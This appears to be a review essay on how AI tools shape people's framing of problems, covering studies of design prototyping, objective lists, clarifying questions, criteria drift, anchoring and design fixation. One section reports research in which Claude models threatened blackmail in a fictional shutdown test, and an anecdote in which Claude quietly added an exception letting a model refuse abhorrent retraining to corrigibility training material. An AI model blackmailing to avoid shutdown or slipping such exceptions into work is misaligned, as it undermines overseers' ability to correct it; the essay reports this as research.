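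"Wrong" here means different from what the benchmark's tests require. In the example, the models' interpretation is arguably the more natural one, and the person who wrote the description failed to say what they meant. Some of the 32% may also come from hard problems that had complete descriptions but that the models misunderstood in the same way each time. Even so, the method fails the programmers who most need a warning, those with unusual intentions, because it gives no warning when the programs agree.

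### Unrequested decisions in a design study

A test can catch a wrong maximum, but no test exists when people use AI to design something for themselves, and they may come to like a decision they never asked for. Bhat, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, watched 14 people redesign the Apple or Google health app with Figma Make, a tool that turns written requests into working prototypes. Participants first rated nine statements about health apps and brainstormed on sticky notes, then wrote prompts while thinking aloud.

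The prototypes contained many design decisions that participants had not requested, and participants often kept them. One woman rejected the tool's progress bar for her menstrual cycle. The tool offered four alternatives, and the resulting design tracked the phases of the cycle, which she said she "wouldn't have actually thought of". Another participant asked for a leaderboard of daily steps. The tool also added a message showing how many more steps she needed to reach third place, which she found motivating.

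Other additions were unwelcome. One participant wanted her app to adjust for holidays and illness. The tool added a "move goal multiplier" that changed her exercise target automatically, but she wanted the app to ask her how to adjust it. The tool also kept some defaults despite explicit instructions. Another participant supplied a picture and asked for a chatbot that would turn the navigation bar into a text field, but the tool kept the usual chat window and changed only a label. All three chatbots in the study followed the same template.

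On average, participants rated their sense of control over the design at 4.29 out of 5. Judging from their comments, this feeling seemed to depend more on whether they liked the tool's decisions than on who had made them, so the rating is weak evidence of who framed the problem. Bhat and colleagues describe an attribution problem. Once a participant has accepted or modified a feature she didn't request, the finished prototype no longer shows which parts she wanted and which came from the tool. Participants also tended to refine what the tool produced rather than start again, which may be a sign of design fixation, the tendency to stick to the features of an example. Bhat and colleagues suggest keeping every prompt and output, and showing people several versions before they start refining one.

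Participants ranked privacy third among six design values, yet nobody prompted for a privacy feature. The researchers suggest that privacy is hard to see in an interface because it depends on settings and rules behind the screen. The study's materials may also have contributed, since none of the nine statements used to start the brainstorming was about privacy. Anyone who relied on the prototypes alone to learn what participants wanted would wrongly conclude that they didn't care about privacy.

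The study has no comparison group, most participants were students or young adults, and each session lasted about an hour. A single change could take the tool several minutes, so some participants dropped ideas or packed many requests into one prompt. The results are good evidence that an AI tool adds decisions the user didn't make, but not of how often it does so in ordinary use.

### Whether specifications are where human values enter

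People's values can reach an AI system through more than the specifications they write. A model that warns travellers about storms without being asked, for example, must have acquired that default from something other than the request. The worry about problem framing rests on the assumption that values reach a system through specifications, but every unstated objective would be lost only if that were the only route.

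Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced one undesirable default to a gap in safety training. In a fictional test, Anthropic gave its Claude models a goal, told them that engineers were about to shut them down, and provided material they could use for blackmail. Some of the models from 2025 used it. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and did not cover a model acting on its own with tools. Without such training, they concluded, the model fell back on the text from which it had first learned language, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

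Two findings support this explanation. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI character another name, as if the safety training applied only to "Claude". Misbehaviour also fell after further training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. If the explanation is right, some of the values Claude used where its objectives were unstated came from novelists who were not trying to specify how an AI should behave.

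Developers can deliberately replace such defaults, with varying success. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations like those in the test, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%. Training on conversations in which the AI advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with only 3 million tokens (fragments of words) instead of 85 million, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

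In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. So a developer's written values can affect behaviour in situations the text does not mention, especially when the training explains the reasons for them. The experiments used older and mostly mid-sized models from one company, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

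Seven months later, a less hopeful colleague at Anthropic, Lindsey (2026), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues had to try many kinds of training to find a few that generalised. But a user in an unusual situation cannot know whether the AI will still act on the developer's values.

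Developers do not choose every default. Companies often train a new model on answers written by an earlier one, and Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that traits of the earlier model carry over to the new one. At Google DeepMind, they studied traits in a version of Gemini that included confusion about the date and blackmail in the same fictional test. For some small sets of prompts, removing the prompts from the training data did not eliminate these two traits, but keeping the prompts and having a different model answer them did.

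The premise is therefore only partly true. A developer's constitution is a specification, though the user did not write it, while old novels and inherited traits are not specifications. Common objectives, such as safety and readable answers, can reach a system by any of these routes. An objective particular to one person can reach it only if it appears in something the system can read. A model could not learn from training that this owner would rather spend more money than make the people on the top floor wait. For objectives like that, her specification matters as much as the premise suggests.

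Defaults can also get into the specification when an AI system drafts it. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare training documents that would make a model see itself as strongly corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct and retrain it. He asked for this to be believable "even in extreme cases". Claude's draft added an exception, under which a model might decline a change it found abhorrent. The training worked for other beliefs, but the model's consent to objectionable retraining stayed at zero however much of the material he used. Lundqvist found out about the exception only when he asked Claude why the experiment hadn't worked. This is one user's anecdote, and the exception may not explain the whole failure.

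## How AI lists, questions and drafts bring out missing objectives

An AI system that fills gaps in a request can also show the person those gaps before it acts. People recognise far more of their objectives than they can recall, so almost any way of showing them plausible objectives should make their frames more complete. An LLM can list objectives for the elevator owner to accept or reject, ask her questions, or draft a plan for her to react to. If the plan shuts the elevators for six weeks, she may realise that she wants to avoid disruption.

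The best argument that AI strengthens problem framing is that its lists, questions and drafts bring out objectives people had missed. The experimental support is strongest for questions. The main test of AI lists involved no users, and the studies of drafts are small. Nearly all of this research measures the frame or the finished work, not what people can do afterwards without AI.

### Lists of sensible objectives that make poor sets

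In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, the decision analysts Simon and Siebert compared AI-generated lists of objectives with lists from six published papers. In each paper, experts had worked out the objectives for an organisation or a policy: evacuating large buildings, appraising junior soldiers, defence energy, cybersecurity, automated driving, and choosing which early-stage drugs to develop. Simon and Siebert avoided personal decisions because people's objectives differ too much for any list to serve as a reference.

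For each decision, the researchers gave GPT-4o Mini two prompts. The simple prompt asked in one sentence for a set of objectives, each beginning with "maximize" or "minimize". The detailed prompt also defined nine properties of a good set and told the model to give fundamental objectives, not means objectives. The researchers then rated all 12 sets on the nine properties from 1 to 7, and at least one of each original paper's authors checked the ratings.

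| Property | What it requires | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Everyone involved can follow it | 6.25 |
| Controllable | The choice of option affects it | 5 |
| Measurable | It has a clear measure | 5 |
| Operational | The information needed is obtainable | 5 |
| Essential | The set has only objectives that the decision needs | 3 |
| Nonredundant | Nothing counts twice | 3 |
| Complete | The set covers everything that might reasonably affect the choice | 2.75 |
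| Decomposable | People can judge each objective separately from the others | 2.75 |
| Concise | Similar objectives form one group | 2 |

The model did well on most properties of individual objectives but badly on properties of the whole set. Eleven of the 12 sets had 20 objectives, but that did not make them complete. Both evacuation lists left out the risks to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives, and both driving lists left out speed and comfort. The most complete lists were for defence energy, where the experts had taken their objectives from public documents that the model had probably seen. If that is why those lists were more complete, an AI list will be most complete where people have already written the objectives down.

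Means objectives caused much of the problem. For automated driving, the model proposed minimising response time, which matters only because it makes the car safer. Anyone who scores options on both response time and safety counts part of safety twice. Double counting could reverse the decision in the elevator case. Suppose the owner cares equally about keeping her tenants and keeping costs low, and scores two options from 0 to 10 on each. An LLM then suggests two more objectives, and she accepts them because both sound reasonable.

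| | New motor | Mirrors |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tenants | 8 | 7 |
| Keep costs low | 2 | 9 |
| **Average of her two fundamental objectives** | **5** | **8** |
| Shorten the wait | 10 | 0 |
| Increase elevator speed | 10 | 0 |
| **Average of all four** | **7.5** | **4** |

Telling the model to avoid means objectives barely helped. The detailed prompts raised 15 of 54 ratings, ten of them by only half a point, and lowered six. Simon and Siebert suspect that the distinction between fundamental and means objectives is familiar to decision analysts but too rare in ordinary writing for an LLM to learn it well. In a further test on two of the decisions, they gave the model advice on how to think up objectives and then an expert's critique of its first attempt. The two steps together cut the sets to six objectives and raised the nonredundancy ratings from 2 and 2.5 to 5, though completeness hardly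 changed. Either step alone helped much less. The critique has to come from someone who already understands the distinction, and most users don't.

GPT-4o Mini was a small model, and current ones may well follow the instruction better, though the main results held when the researchers ran some of the prompts on larger models from 2025. The study also included no lists by ordinary people, which is a bigger limitation. The only comparison with them comes from Keeney, who read the two evacuation lists and called them "better than most individuals could create". He added that neither was fit for a quality decision analysis, which should evaluate options only on fundamental objectives. This is one expert's opinion of two lists, but few people have seen more lists by individuals than he has.

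Simon and Siebert recommend a procedure in four steps:

1. People write their own list first, so that the AI's suggestions do not anchor them. The model produces a separate list from a detailed prompt.
2. People merge the lists. They keep an objective that appears on only one list if it is essential and not redundant.
3. The model improves individual objectives, for example by making them clearer or easier to measure. People then group similar objectives and remove overlaps.
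4. Everyone involved checks that the final set fits the decision, and they return to an earlier step if it does not.

They demonstrate this on the defence energy decision, starting from a rough human list of nine objectives and an AI list of 12. The final set has six objectives, all with a counterpart on the human list. The AI list added two more when the lists were merged, but the researchers later folded one into a broader objective and removed the other because its effects were already counted elsewhere. They made up the human list, so the example illustrates the steps but is not evidence that AI improves the result.

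The ratings support the conclusion that an LLM is useful for thinking of candidate objectives, but that someone else should decide which belong in the set. A press release from Siebert's institution, MCI's *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins* (2026), goes further than the ratings do in stating that AI does not understand which suggestions truly matter.

### Questions that draw out a preference

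A good question can take the owner straight to an item that bears on her choice, without making her read the many irrelevant ones in a long list. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, were among the first to have an LLM conduct the interview. GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes about which online articles they like, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. It asked some groups open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and gave others borderline cases it had made up for them to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from the interview or the paragraph.

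In six of ten comparisons, the interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, although the difference for stealing bread was not statistically significant. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing.

The email task shows why questions help. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". A question about a borderline case could have revealed that the written rule didn't match what this person wanted. On this task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs people wrote than with no information about them.

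Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences. People who had talked to GPT-4 judged the new cases much as other participants did. This is evidence against a general push in one direction, but the check compared group averages, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

GPT-4 had only a prompt telling it to ask informative questions. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model to ask better ones. They define a question's value as the expected worth of the best option after the user answers, minus the worth of the best option now.

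Suppose the elevator owner is equally likely to want shorter waits for their own sake or only fewer complaints. A motor is worth 10 to her in the first case and 4 in the second, and mirrors are worth 1 and 9. Without asking which she wants, the assistant's better choice is the motor, which averages 7 against 5 for the mirrors. If it asks, it can recommend the motor in the first case and the mirrors in the second, for an average of 9.5, so the question is worth 2.5. Asking what colour the mirror frames should be is worth nothing at this stage if no answer would change the recommendation.

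To teach a small model to ask about missing details, M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model questioned a simulated user and earned a reward for each hidden detail it recovered. With the same number of questions, training raised the share recovered from 28% to 78%. When the model could not ask anything, it recovered about 14% with or without training, so the improvement came from its questions. When it could choose when to stop asking, however, it usually stopped too early and recovered less.

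The researchers then had 76 people describe target pictures to the trained and untrained versions over 456 sessions. The trained version produced images closer to the targets, with fewer questions and in less time. This is good evidence that AI can learn to draw out what a person has left unsaid. But the participants had the target in front of them, so they already knew what they wanted and only had to convey it. The definition of a question's value has the same limit. It treats the worth of each option to the user as fixed, so it doesn't cover an owner who works out what she wants while answering.

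### Vague requests from managers

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, come closer to problem framing. They wrote 30 business scenarios, each containing three of four kinds of ambiguity: missing context, vague terms, conflicting instructions, and sentences with two readings. In one scenario, lonely users are becoming dependent on a company's AI companion. The company's rules forbid features that create dependency, but an investor demands the highest possible daily use. The launch also depends on the outcome of a safety summit, and the product must achieve "broad market adoption", which nobody has defined.

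Four leading models from 2025 had to name the kinds of ambiguity in each scenario, and they got between 83% and 96% right. These scores overstate their ability, because each model had to pick exactly three kinds out of four and random guessing would have scored 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got all three right in 26 of the 30 scenarios, and DeepSeek 3.2 did so in only 15. All four models had the most trouble with sentences that can be read in two ways.

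Three management researchers then answered Gemini's questions about the scenarios. Gemini recommended a course of action for each scenario with all three ambiguities in place, with one, and with none. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the recommendations from 1 to 5. Resolving every ambiguity raised the score for keeping to the constraints from 3.15 to 4.53. The scores for justification and for agreement with the recommendation also rose.

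But clarifying the request did not change the score for how easily a manager could act on Gemini's advice, so a manager can't tell from how practical the advice looks whether it reflects what she meant. For the AI companion, Gemini recommended limits and warnings both before and after the clarification, and mainly the reasons changed. The management researchers were also answering for fictional companies, so they could make up an intention, while a real manager would have to work out her own.

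A model can ask a good question and still accept a bad answer. Ozturk Birim and colleagues rewrote the AI companion scenario so that the manager defined "broad market adoption" as 100 users in the first month, far too low a target for a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide. Three of the four models accepted the target, and only Claude objected. One scenario can't show how often this happens, but it does show that clarifying questions aren't enough when the answer itself needs to be challenged.

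### How questions lower people's guard

Questions can also make people less careful with the recommendation that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment, each with three firm requirements. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant made its recommendation, and the rest got a recommendation straight away. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a requirement. For example, one lock suited people who wanted to install it themselves but took two weeks to arrive, when the scenario required installation within one week.

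People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied than the others. They reviewed the recommendation for 55 seconds on average, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others.

People who had answered the assistant's questions missed errors more often in the parts of the decision it had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with an error in those parts, compared with 43% of those with an error elsewhere. They named the error in 23% of cases when it was in those parts and in 37% when it was elsewhere.

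The way the assistant chose its recommendations might partly explain why people looked harder at some parts than others. It matched its recommendations to the answers people had given, but picked a preference at random where it had not asked. The parts based on random preferences therefore gave people more to object to, and someone who is already unhappy with a paragraph may read it more closely. Even so, the late lock broke a requirement shown next to it on the screen.

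The experiment tested requirements that people had in front of them. Nobody has shown whether answering questions also makes people less likely to notice an objective that neither they nor the assistant has mentioned. This effect seems likely, because noticing such an objective takes the kind of scrutiny that declined in the experiment.

### Drafts that change the problem

People often can't say what they want until they see something they don't want. Design researchers call this problem–solution co-evolution, in which a designer's understanding of the problem and ideas for solving it develop together and change each other. Mary Lou Maher and Josiah Poon proposed the idea in 1996 as a model for computer-aided design, and in 2001 Dorst and Nigel Cross used it to describe how human designers work.

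Guo, Yin and colleagues divide the process into four moves in *Empirical Study of Problem-solution Co-evolution in Human-GAI Collaborative Conceptual Design* (2024). A designer can refine the problem, go from the problem to a possible solution, refine a solution, or go from a solution back to the problem. Only the last move brings out objectives that were missing from the start. When the elevator owner reads that a new motor means closing the elevators for six weeks, her problem changes from "shorten the wait" to "shorten the wait without closing the elevators", which rules out the motor but not the mirrors.

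AI lets people produce drafts with very little effort, so they could do this more often and earlier, before they have spent money on a solution. Guo and colleagues studied 20 novice designers in four groups of five. Each person designed a baby seat and a musical toy, with 30 minutes for each. One group used ChatGPT, one used the image generator Midjourney, one used both, and one worked without AI. Afterwards, the designers watched recordings of their sessions and explained their thinking.

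| Group | Experts' average rating of the designs (1–7) | Instances of abductive reasoning per designer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.59 | 10.6 |
| ChatGPT | 4.24 | 17.8 |
| Midjourney | 4.34 | 37.8 |
| Both | 4.10 | 15.2 |

Abductive reasoning here means proposing a guess that would explain something or achieve a desired result. The researchers identified it partly by words such as "maybe" and "could", and they conclude that AI raises creativity by prompting people to make such guesses. Using both tools led to slightly lower ratings than using either one alone, possibly because the AI then did more of the reasoning and the designers mostly evaluated its output.

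Each group had only five people, so one or two good designers could account for much of the difference in ratings. Midjourney users also had many pictures to talk about when they watched their recordings, which may have inflated their count. The experts rated the designs, not the designers' understanding of the problem. The researchers classified every move between problem and solution, but they do not report how often each group moved from a solution back to the problem, which would have been the most direct test of whether drafts bring out new objectives.

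Sato (2026), in *Vibe to Code*, observed that step more closely. Five designers with 11 to 20 years of experience thought aloud while using Figma Make to design the top of a web page for a fictional software company. One asked for a page that was modern and trustworthy but not too rigid, and got something that looked like a bank's website. "Actually, what did I mean by 'modern'?" the designer said, and then asked for the style of a software start-up.

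The designers reflected on their own thinking in seven of ten exchanges when only the meaning or mood of a draft was wrong, in one of six when only the layout was wrong, and in four of eleven when both were wrong. People may therefore learn more from a draft with the wrong mood than from one with the wrong layout, though the numbers are tiny and a third of all the exchanges came from one designer. Sato also counted remarks about having phrased a request badly as deep reflection, so some of the seven may be about wording rather than what the designer wanted.

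The fifth designer never reflected in this way. Unhappy with the drafts, this designer gave increasingly precise instructions, down to the colour code and the roundness of the buttons. The tool followed most of them, but the designer said, "The numbers are right, but something's off," and soon wanted to stop. Sato suggests that drafts help only if the person and the AI already share a basic idea of the task. This designer also had the least experience with AI tools, which may be the simpler explanation.

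### Criteria that change as people grade

Rubric writers learn from drafts in the same way. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched people build criteria for judging LLM outputs. They found that people needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. They call the resulting changes in criteria "criteria drift".

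Some of the drift was clearly useful. When participants saw a new type of bad output, they wanted to add a criterion for it. In the same way, the elevator owner can add "tenants can still report faults" to her rubric after reading a plan that includes taking down the complaints notice, even if she hadn't thought of it before.

But participants also reinterpreted their existing criteria to fit what the LLM tended to produce. An owner who asked for low cost might read ten expensive plans and decide that "low" means anything under a million dollars. She has then lowered her standard rather than discovered a missing objective, and the AI has taken over part of the framing. Someone who sees only the old and new rubrics can't easily tell which has happened.

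*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt about criteria written by experts and ordinary users. Some themes became less common in their criteria after they reviewed outputs, perhaps because concrete examples narrowed their attention. Criteria written by LLMs also changed to fit the outputs provided. An LLM isn't trying to recall its own objectives, so at least some of this drift is probably a reaction to the examples. A researcher could separate people's own objectives from such reactions by showing them outputs from different models. Criteria that appear whichever model people saw are more likely to be their own.

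Newer tools treat drift as a normal part of the work. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which helps people derive scoring rules from examples instead of asking for the rules at the start. It warns that people must also compare outputs to see which criteria separate one score from another, and that the rules together have to cover every case. Similarly, each objective in an AI's list may be sound while the list as a whole does not work.

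### Better frames or better framers

A person can end up with a better frame without having done more of the framing. Xu, Konnova and colleagues (2025), in *Productive vs. Reflective*, varied how much of the framing people did themselves. They gave 47 people a problem statement to rewrite after an exercise called Five Whys. The exercise is to ask why the problem exists, then why that cause exists, and so on. For one group, an LLM filled in the whole exercise and people edited the result. For another, the LLM asked the "why" questions one at a time and people wrote the answers. A third group had no AI.

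Both AI groups framed the problem more broadly than the group without AI. People given the completed exercise spent more time reading and pulling the material together, while those given step-by-step questions spent more time writing and revising and were more confident in their process. If people learn to frame problems by doing it, step-by-step questions should teach more than a completed exercise. Xu and colleagues did not test this by giving people a new problem without AI.

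The other studies have the same gap. M R and colleagues trained a system that became better at asking questions, but they did not test whether users became better at describing what they want. Simon and Siebert suggest that AI lists could train people to identify objectives in daily life, which is plausible but untested.

Sato's designers show that the same kind of draft can affect practice very differently. The one who wondered what "modern" meant had to find an answer before writing the next prompt. Another wanted a "warm" page, could not put the idea into words, and asked the AI for three variations. One was close, and the designer ended the session very satisfied without having to say what "warm" meant.

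## How early examples and first answers narrow later thinking

A list or draft that reminds someone of one missing objective may also keep her from looking for the rest. Psychologists and design researchers studied two such effects long before LLMs existed. In design fixation, people asked for new ideas stick to the features of an example or their first idea. In anchoring, a first value or answer pulls later judgements toward it.

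Fixation limits which options a person comes up with, while anchoring shifts her judgment of something she has already been shown. Suppose an LLM tells the elevator owner that a new motor would cut complaints by 60%. If she then estimates 50%, when she would have said 20% on her own, the LLM's number has anchored her. If every plan she sketches afterwards includes a motor, she is fixated. She might easily correct her estimate and still never think of installing mirrors.

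### The founding experiments

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Everyone could see that the wheel had nothing to do with Africa, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

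In another of their experiments, students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by too little. An anchor can therefore be a person's own unfinished first answer as well as a number given to them.

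Research on design fixation began with experiments that David Jansson and Steven Smith published in 1991. *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso, 2017) recounts how student designers worked alone on a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. Some also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws, such as features that contradicted the brief. These students tended to repeat the picture's key features, including the flaws, even when they had been told to avoid particular ones. They produced about as many designs as the other students, so the example affected the content of their ideas more than the number.

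The flaws make this experiment convincing because nobody would copy them on purpose. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso point out that later researchers usually count repeated features without checking whether the designer meant to repeat them. Deliberate copying is often sensible because a standard part may contain years of undocumented refinement, and in aerospace or medicine a change can be expensive to test and certify.

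*Exposure effects in design idea generation* considers a more mundane explanation, that examples show people some of the ideas they would have had anyway. If the owner could have thought of five plans and someone shows her two of them, she has only three left to find. An experimenter would see fewer new ideas even though the plans she saw had not influenced what else she thought of. This explanation can't easily account for copied flaws, but it may account for some of the loss of variety in other experiments.

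### When examples help

Examples can also improve people's ideas. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) is a meta-analysis of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced more ideas related to them and covered fewer categories, as the fixation account predicts. But their ideas were also more novel on average, and ideas that copied more from the examples tended to be of higher quality. The gains were larger when people saw fewer and less common examples, and a single uncommon one helped most. Sio and colleagues suggest that such an example leads people to search one remote area in depth instead of moving between familiar ones.

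Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011) proposed in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* that some examples restrict people's thinking and others stimulate it. In the elevator case, a picture of a faster motor would probably keep the owner thinking of the usual answers, while a picture of mirrors might lead her to consider a window, a noticeboard or seats.

The studies behind the average disagree a lot. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 similar experiments, found that they tested 14 different variables and varied greatly in both methods and results. The results also depend on the participants. According to *Idea fixation in design*, Purcell and Gero found in 1996 that mechanical engineering students showed fixation but industrial design students did not.

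Knowing about fixation may also protect people from it. *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* gave 12 teams of master's students the three problems from the 1991 experiments. Teams that had first learned what fixation is and what it does copied fewer features than the control group. The sample is small, but the result suggests that explaining fixation works better than just telling people to avoid a feature.

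An LLM's first suggestion is more likely to be a common example, like the motor, than an uncommon one, like the mirrors, because models tend to fill gaps with whatever is usual. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* that generative models themselves show design fixation, partly because their training data is unbalanced. They had ten novice designers create office chairs with GPT-4o and the image generator Midjourney, and collected 96 designs. If they are right, AI by default supplies common examples, which Sio and colleagues found less helpful than uncommon ones. Users can ask for uncommon examples, but they have to think of doing so.

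### An image generator that made copying worse

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first experiments to measure fixation with generative AI, reported in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*. They asked 60 people with some experience of visual design to spend 20 minutes sketching as many avatars as they could for a kind, caring and intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw the same example, a small robot with 14 distinctive features. A third worked without help, a third could use Google's image search, and a third could use Midjourney.

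A sketch's fixation score was the number of the robot's features it repeated, divided by 14. To measure variety, two raters who did not know which group each sketch came from sorted all 277 sketches into 83 types and counted how many types each person drew. Originality was the share of other participants who drew nothing of the same type. The figures below are estimates from the paper's statistical models, converted into everyday units.

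| Measure | No help | Image search | Midjourney | Probability that Midjourney made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot features repeated per sketch | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 | over 99% |
| Number of sketches | – | 39% fewer | 19% fewer | 76% |
| Types of sketch beyond the first | – | 32% fewer | 25% fewer | 86% |
| Originality | 86% | 85% | 83% | 97% |

Only the effect in the first row is both large and nearly certain. The paper's abstract says that people with AI produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas, but the evidence for the drops in number and variety is moderate, and the researchers call the loss of originality negligible. People with AI also drew less because they spent part of the 20 minutes using the tool. The Midjourney group was no slower per minute of sketching than the group without help.

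Image search did about as much harm as Midjourney. The difference between them in copied features was much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, and people who used image search drew the fewest sketches. So the experiment shows that looking at pictures made people copy more, but gives little reason to think AI pictures are worse than others.

The copying may have started with the prompts. Of the 117 prompts that people wrote, 44% contained a word from the brief and 57% contained "robot", "chatbot" or a similar word. Midjourney returned robots, and 44% of its images resembled the example. Sketches also tended to share more features with the example robot when the images just before them shared more (a correlation of 0.56). This doesn't prove that the images caused the copying, since someone already thinking of robots would both ask for them and draw them. But one participant said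 of the images, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it a little bit".

Some participants moved away from the robot but then got stuck on another idea. One typed "goddess", drew a woman's face from the results and then produced two more very similar faces. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. Their score does not capture it, because a woman's face shares few features with the robot. Another participant began with prompts such as "dragon", moved on to a robot based on Einstein, abandoned it and ended with an abstract design.

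Everyone saw the robot before they opened Midjourney, so the experiment tested whether the AI could help people move past an idea they already had. Most people stayed with that idea, mainly because they described it in the prompt.

### Later experiments that found gains

In two later projects, judges rated design work as more creative when it was made with AI. In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each made advertisements for a university research group in 25-minute sessions, once with ChatGPT's image generator and once without. Five members of the research group, acting as clients, and 155 online volunteers then rated 105 designs without knowing how each was made.

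On a seven-point scale, the clients rated the AI-supported designs 0.8 points more creative and 1.3 points weirder, and the volunteers largely agreed. But neither group found them more useful. The clients also didn't think the AI-supported designs represented their organisation better, and some complained that the images were too busy. When the 36 designers picked their own best design, 17 chose one they had made with AI and 19 chose one they had made without it.

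After each session, the designers also listed unusual uses for everyday objects, a standard test of divergent thinking (coming up with many different ideas). The AI session made no difference overall, but the 12 people who had never designed with AI listed an average of 14.3 uses after it, compared with 12.5 after the session without AI. This might be a real carry-over from working with AI, but it could also be chance, because the subgroup is small and the researchers compared several outcomes.

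*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* provides more useful evidence on the timing of AI assistance. The researchers split a design task into two stages, finding ideas and carrying one out, and randomly assigned people to use AI in the first stage, the second, both or neither. In the first experiment, 192 students, 84 of them design majors, made a poster to promote a rural county in China. In the second, 120 professional designers made an advertisement for a farm product, using a newer image generator. Expert panels rated the work from 1 to 7 after each stage.

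The table shows how much more novel the work was than work by people without AI. The figures for the finished work are approximate because they are sums of the paper's estimates for the two stages.

| When people had AI | Students, after the ideas stage | Students, finished | Professionals, after the ideas stage | Professionals, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas stage only | +1.3 | +1.0 | +2.7 | +1.6 |
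| Second stage only | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Both stages | +0.8 | +0.8 | +2.6 | +1.6 |

People gained most from AI when they had it at the start, and having it in both stages brought no further benefit. Students who were not design majors still benefited from AI in the second stage. Design majors and professionals who used it then did not improve significantly more than those working without it, and they took about 12 and 15 minutes longer, respectively. Recordings showed that they made more revisions, apparently because the AI's output did not fit the way they usually worked.

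The researchers conclude that AI relieves fixation in the ideas stage, and people with AI did try more ideas. Professionals averaged 3.7 with AI and 1.9 without it. But almost everyone in both groups took just one idea into the second stage. The ratings after the first stage may also reflect polish, since a generated image looks more finished than a ten-minute sketch. This would explain why complexity rose more than novelty among the students (97% against 76%) and why the gap between people with and without AI narrowed once everyone had finished their work.

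The researchers measured different things, so these results contradict the avatar experiment less than they seem to. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues counted features copied from an example and compared each person's sketches with one another. In the other two projects, judges assessed whether a single design looked novel. A person can be fixated on an image that a judge, seeing only that image, calls creative. The students in the two-stage experiment gained from Stable Diffusion 1.1, which is older than the version of Midjourney in the avatar study, so the age of the models doesn't explain the difference.

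Neither project counted copied features again, so neither shows whether people copy less with newer image generators. Research on text models is closer to how people frame problems with an LLM. In *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation* (Krajcer, Schut and colleagues, 2026), 35 design students produced 214 concepts with and without ChatGPT. The students found working with ChatGPT quicker and more convenient but were less mentally engaged. Lower engagement might make them less likely to search beyond the first answers they get, though it is not a measure of fixation.

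### Whether people should answer first

Simon and Siebert give the usual advice to write something down before consulting the AI. The two-stage experiments do not test this advice directly. People who had AI from the start produced the more novel work, but those who got it late were refining a design, and nobody offered them alternatives to the ideas they had already found. A proper test would give everyone AI ideas and vary only whether people wrote down their own first.

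The avatar study suggests that people may do most of their sketching after prompting an AI when they can choose the order. The Midjourney group drew only ten of their 92 sketches before typing a prompt.

The effect of order has been easier to test in diagnosis, where each question has one answer. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Some saw the AI's findings at once, and others had to record their own provisional findings first. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

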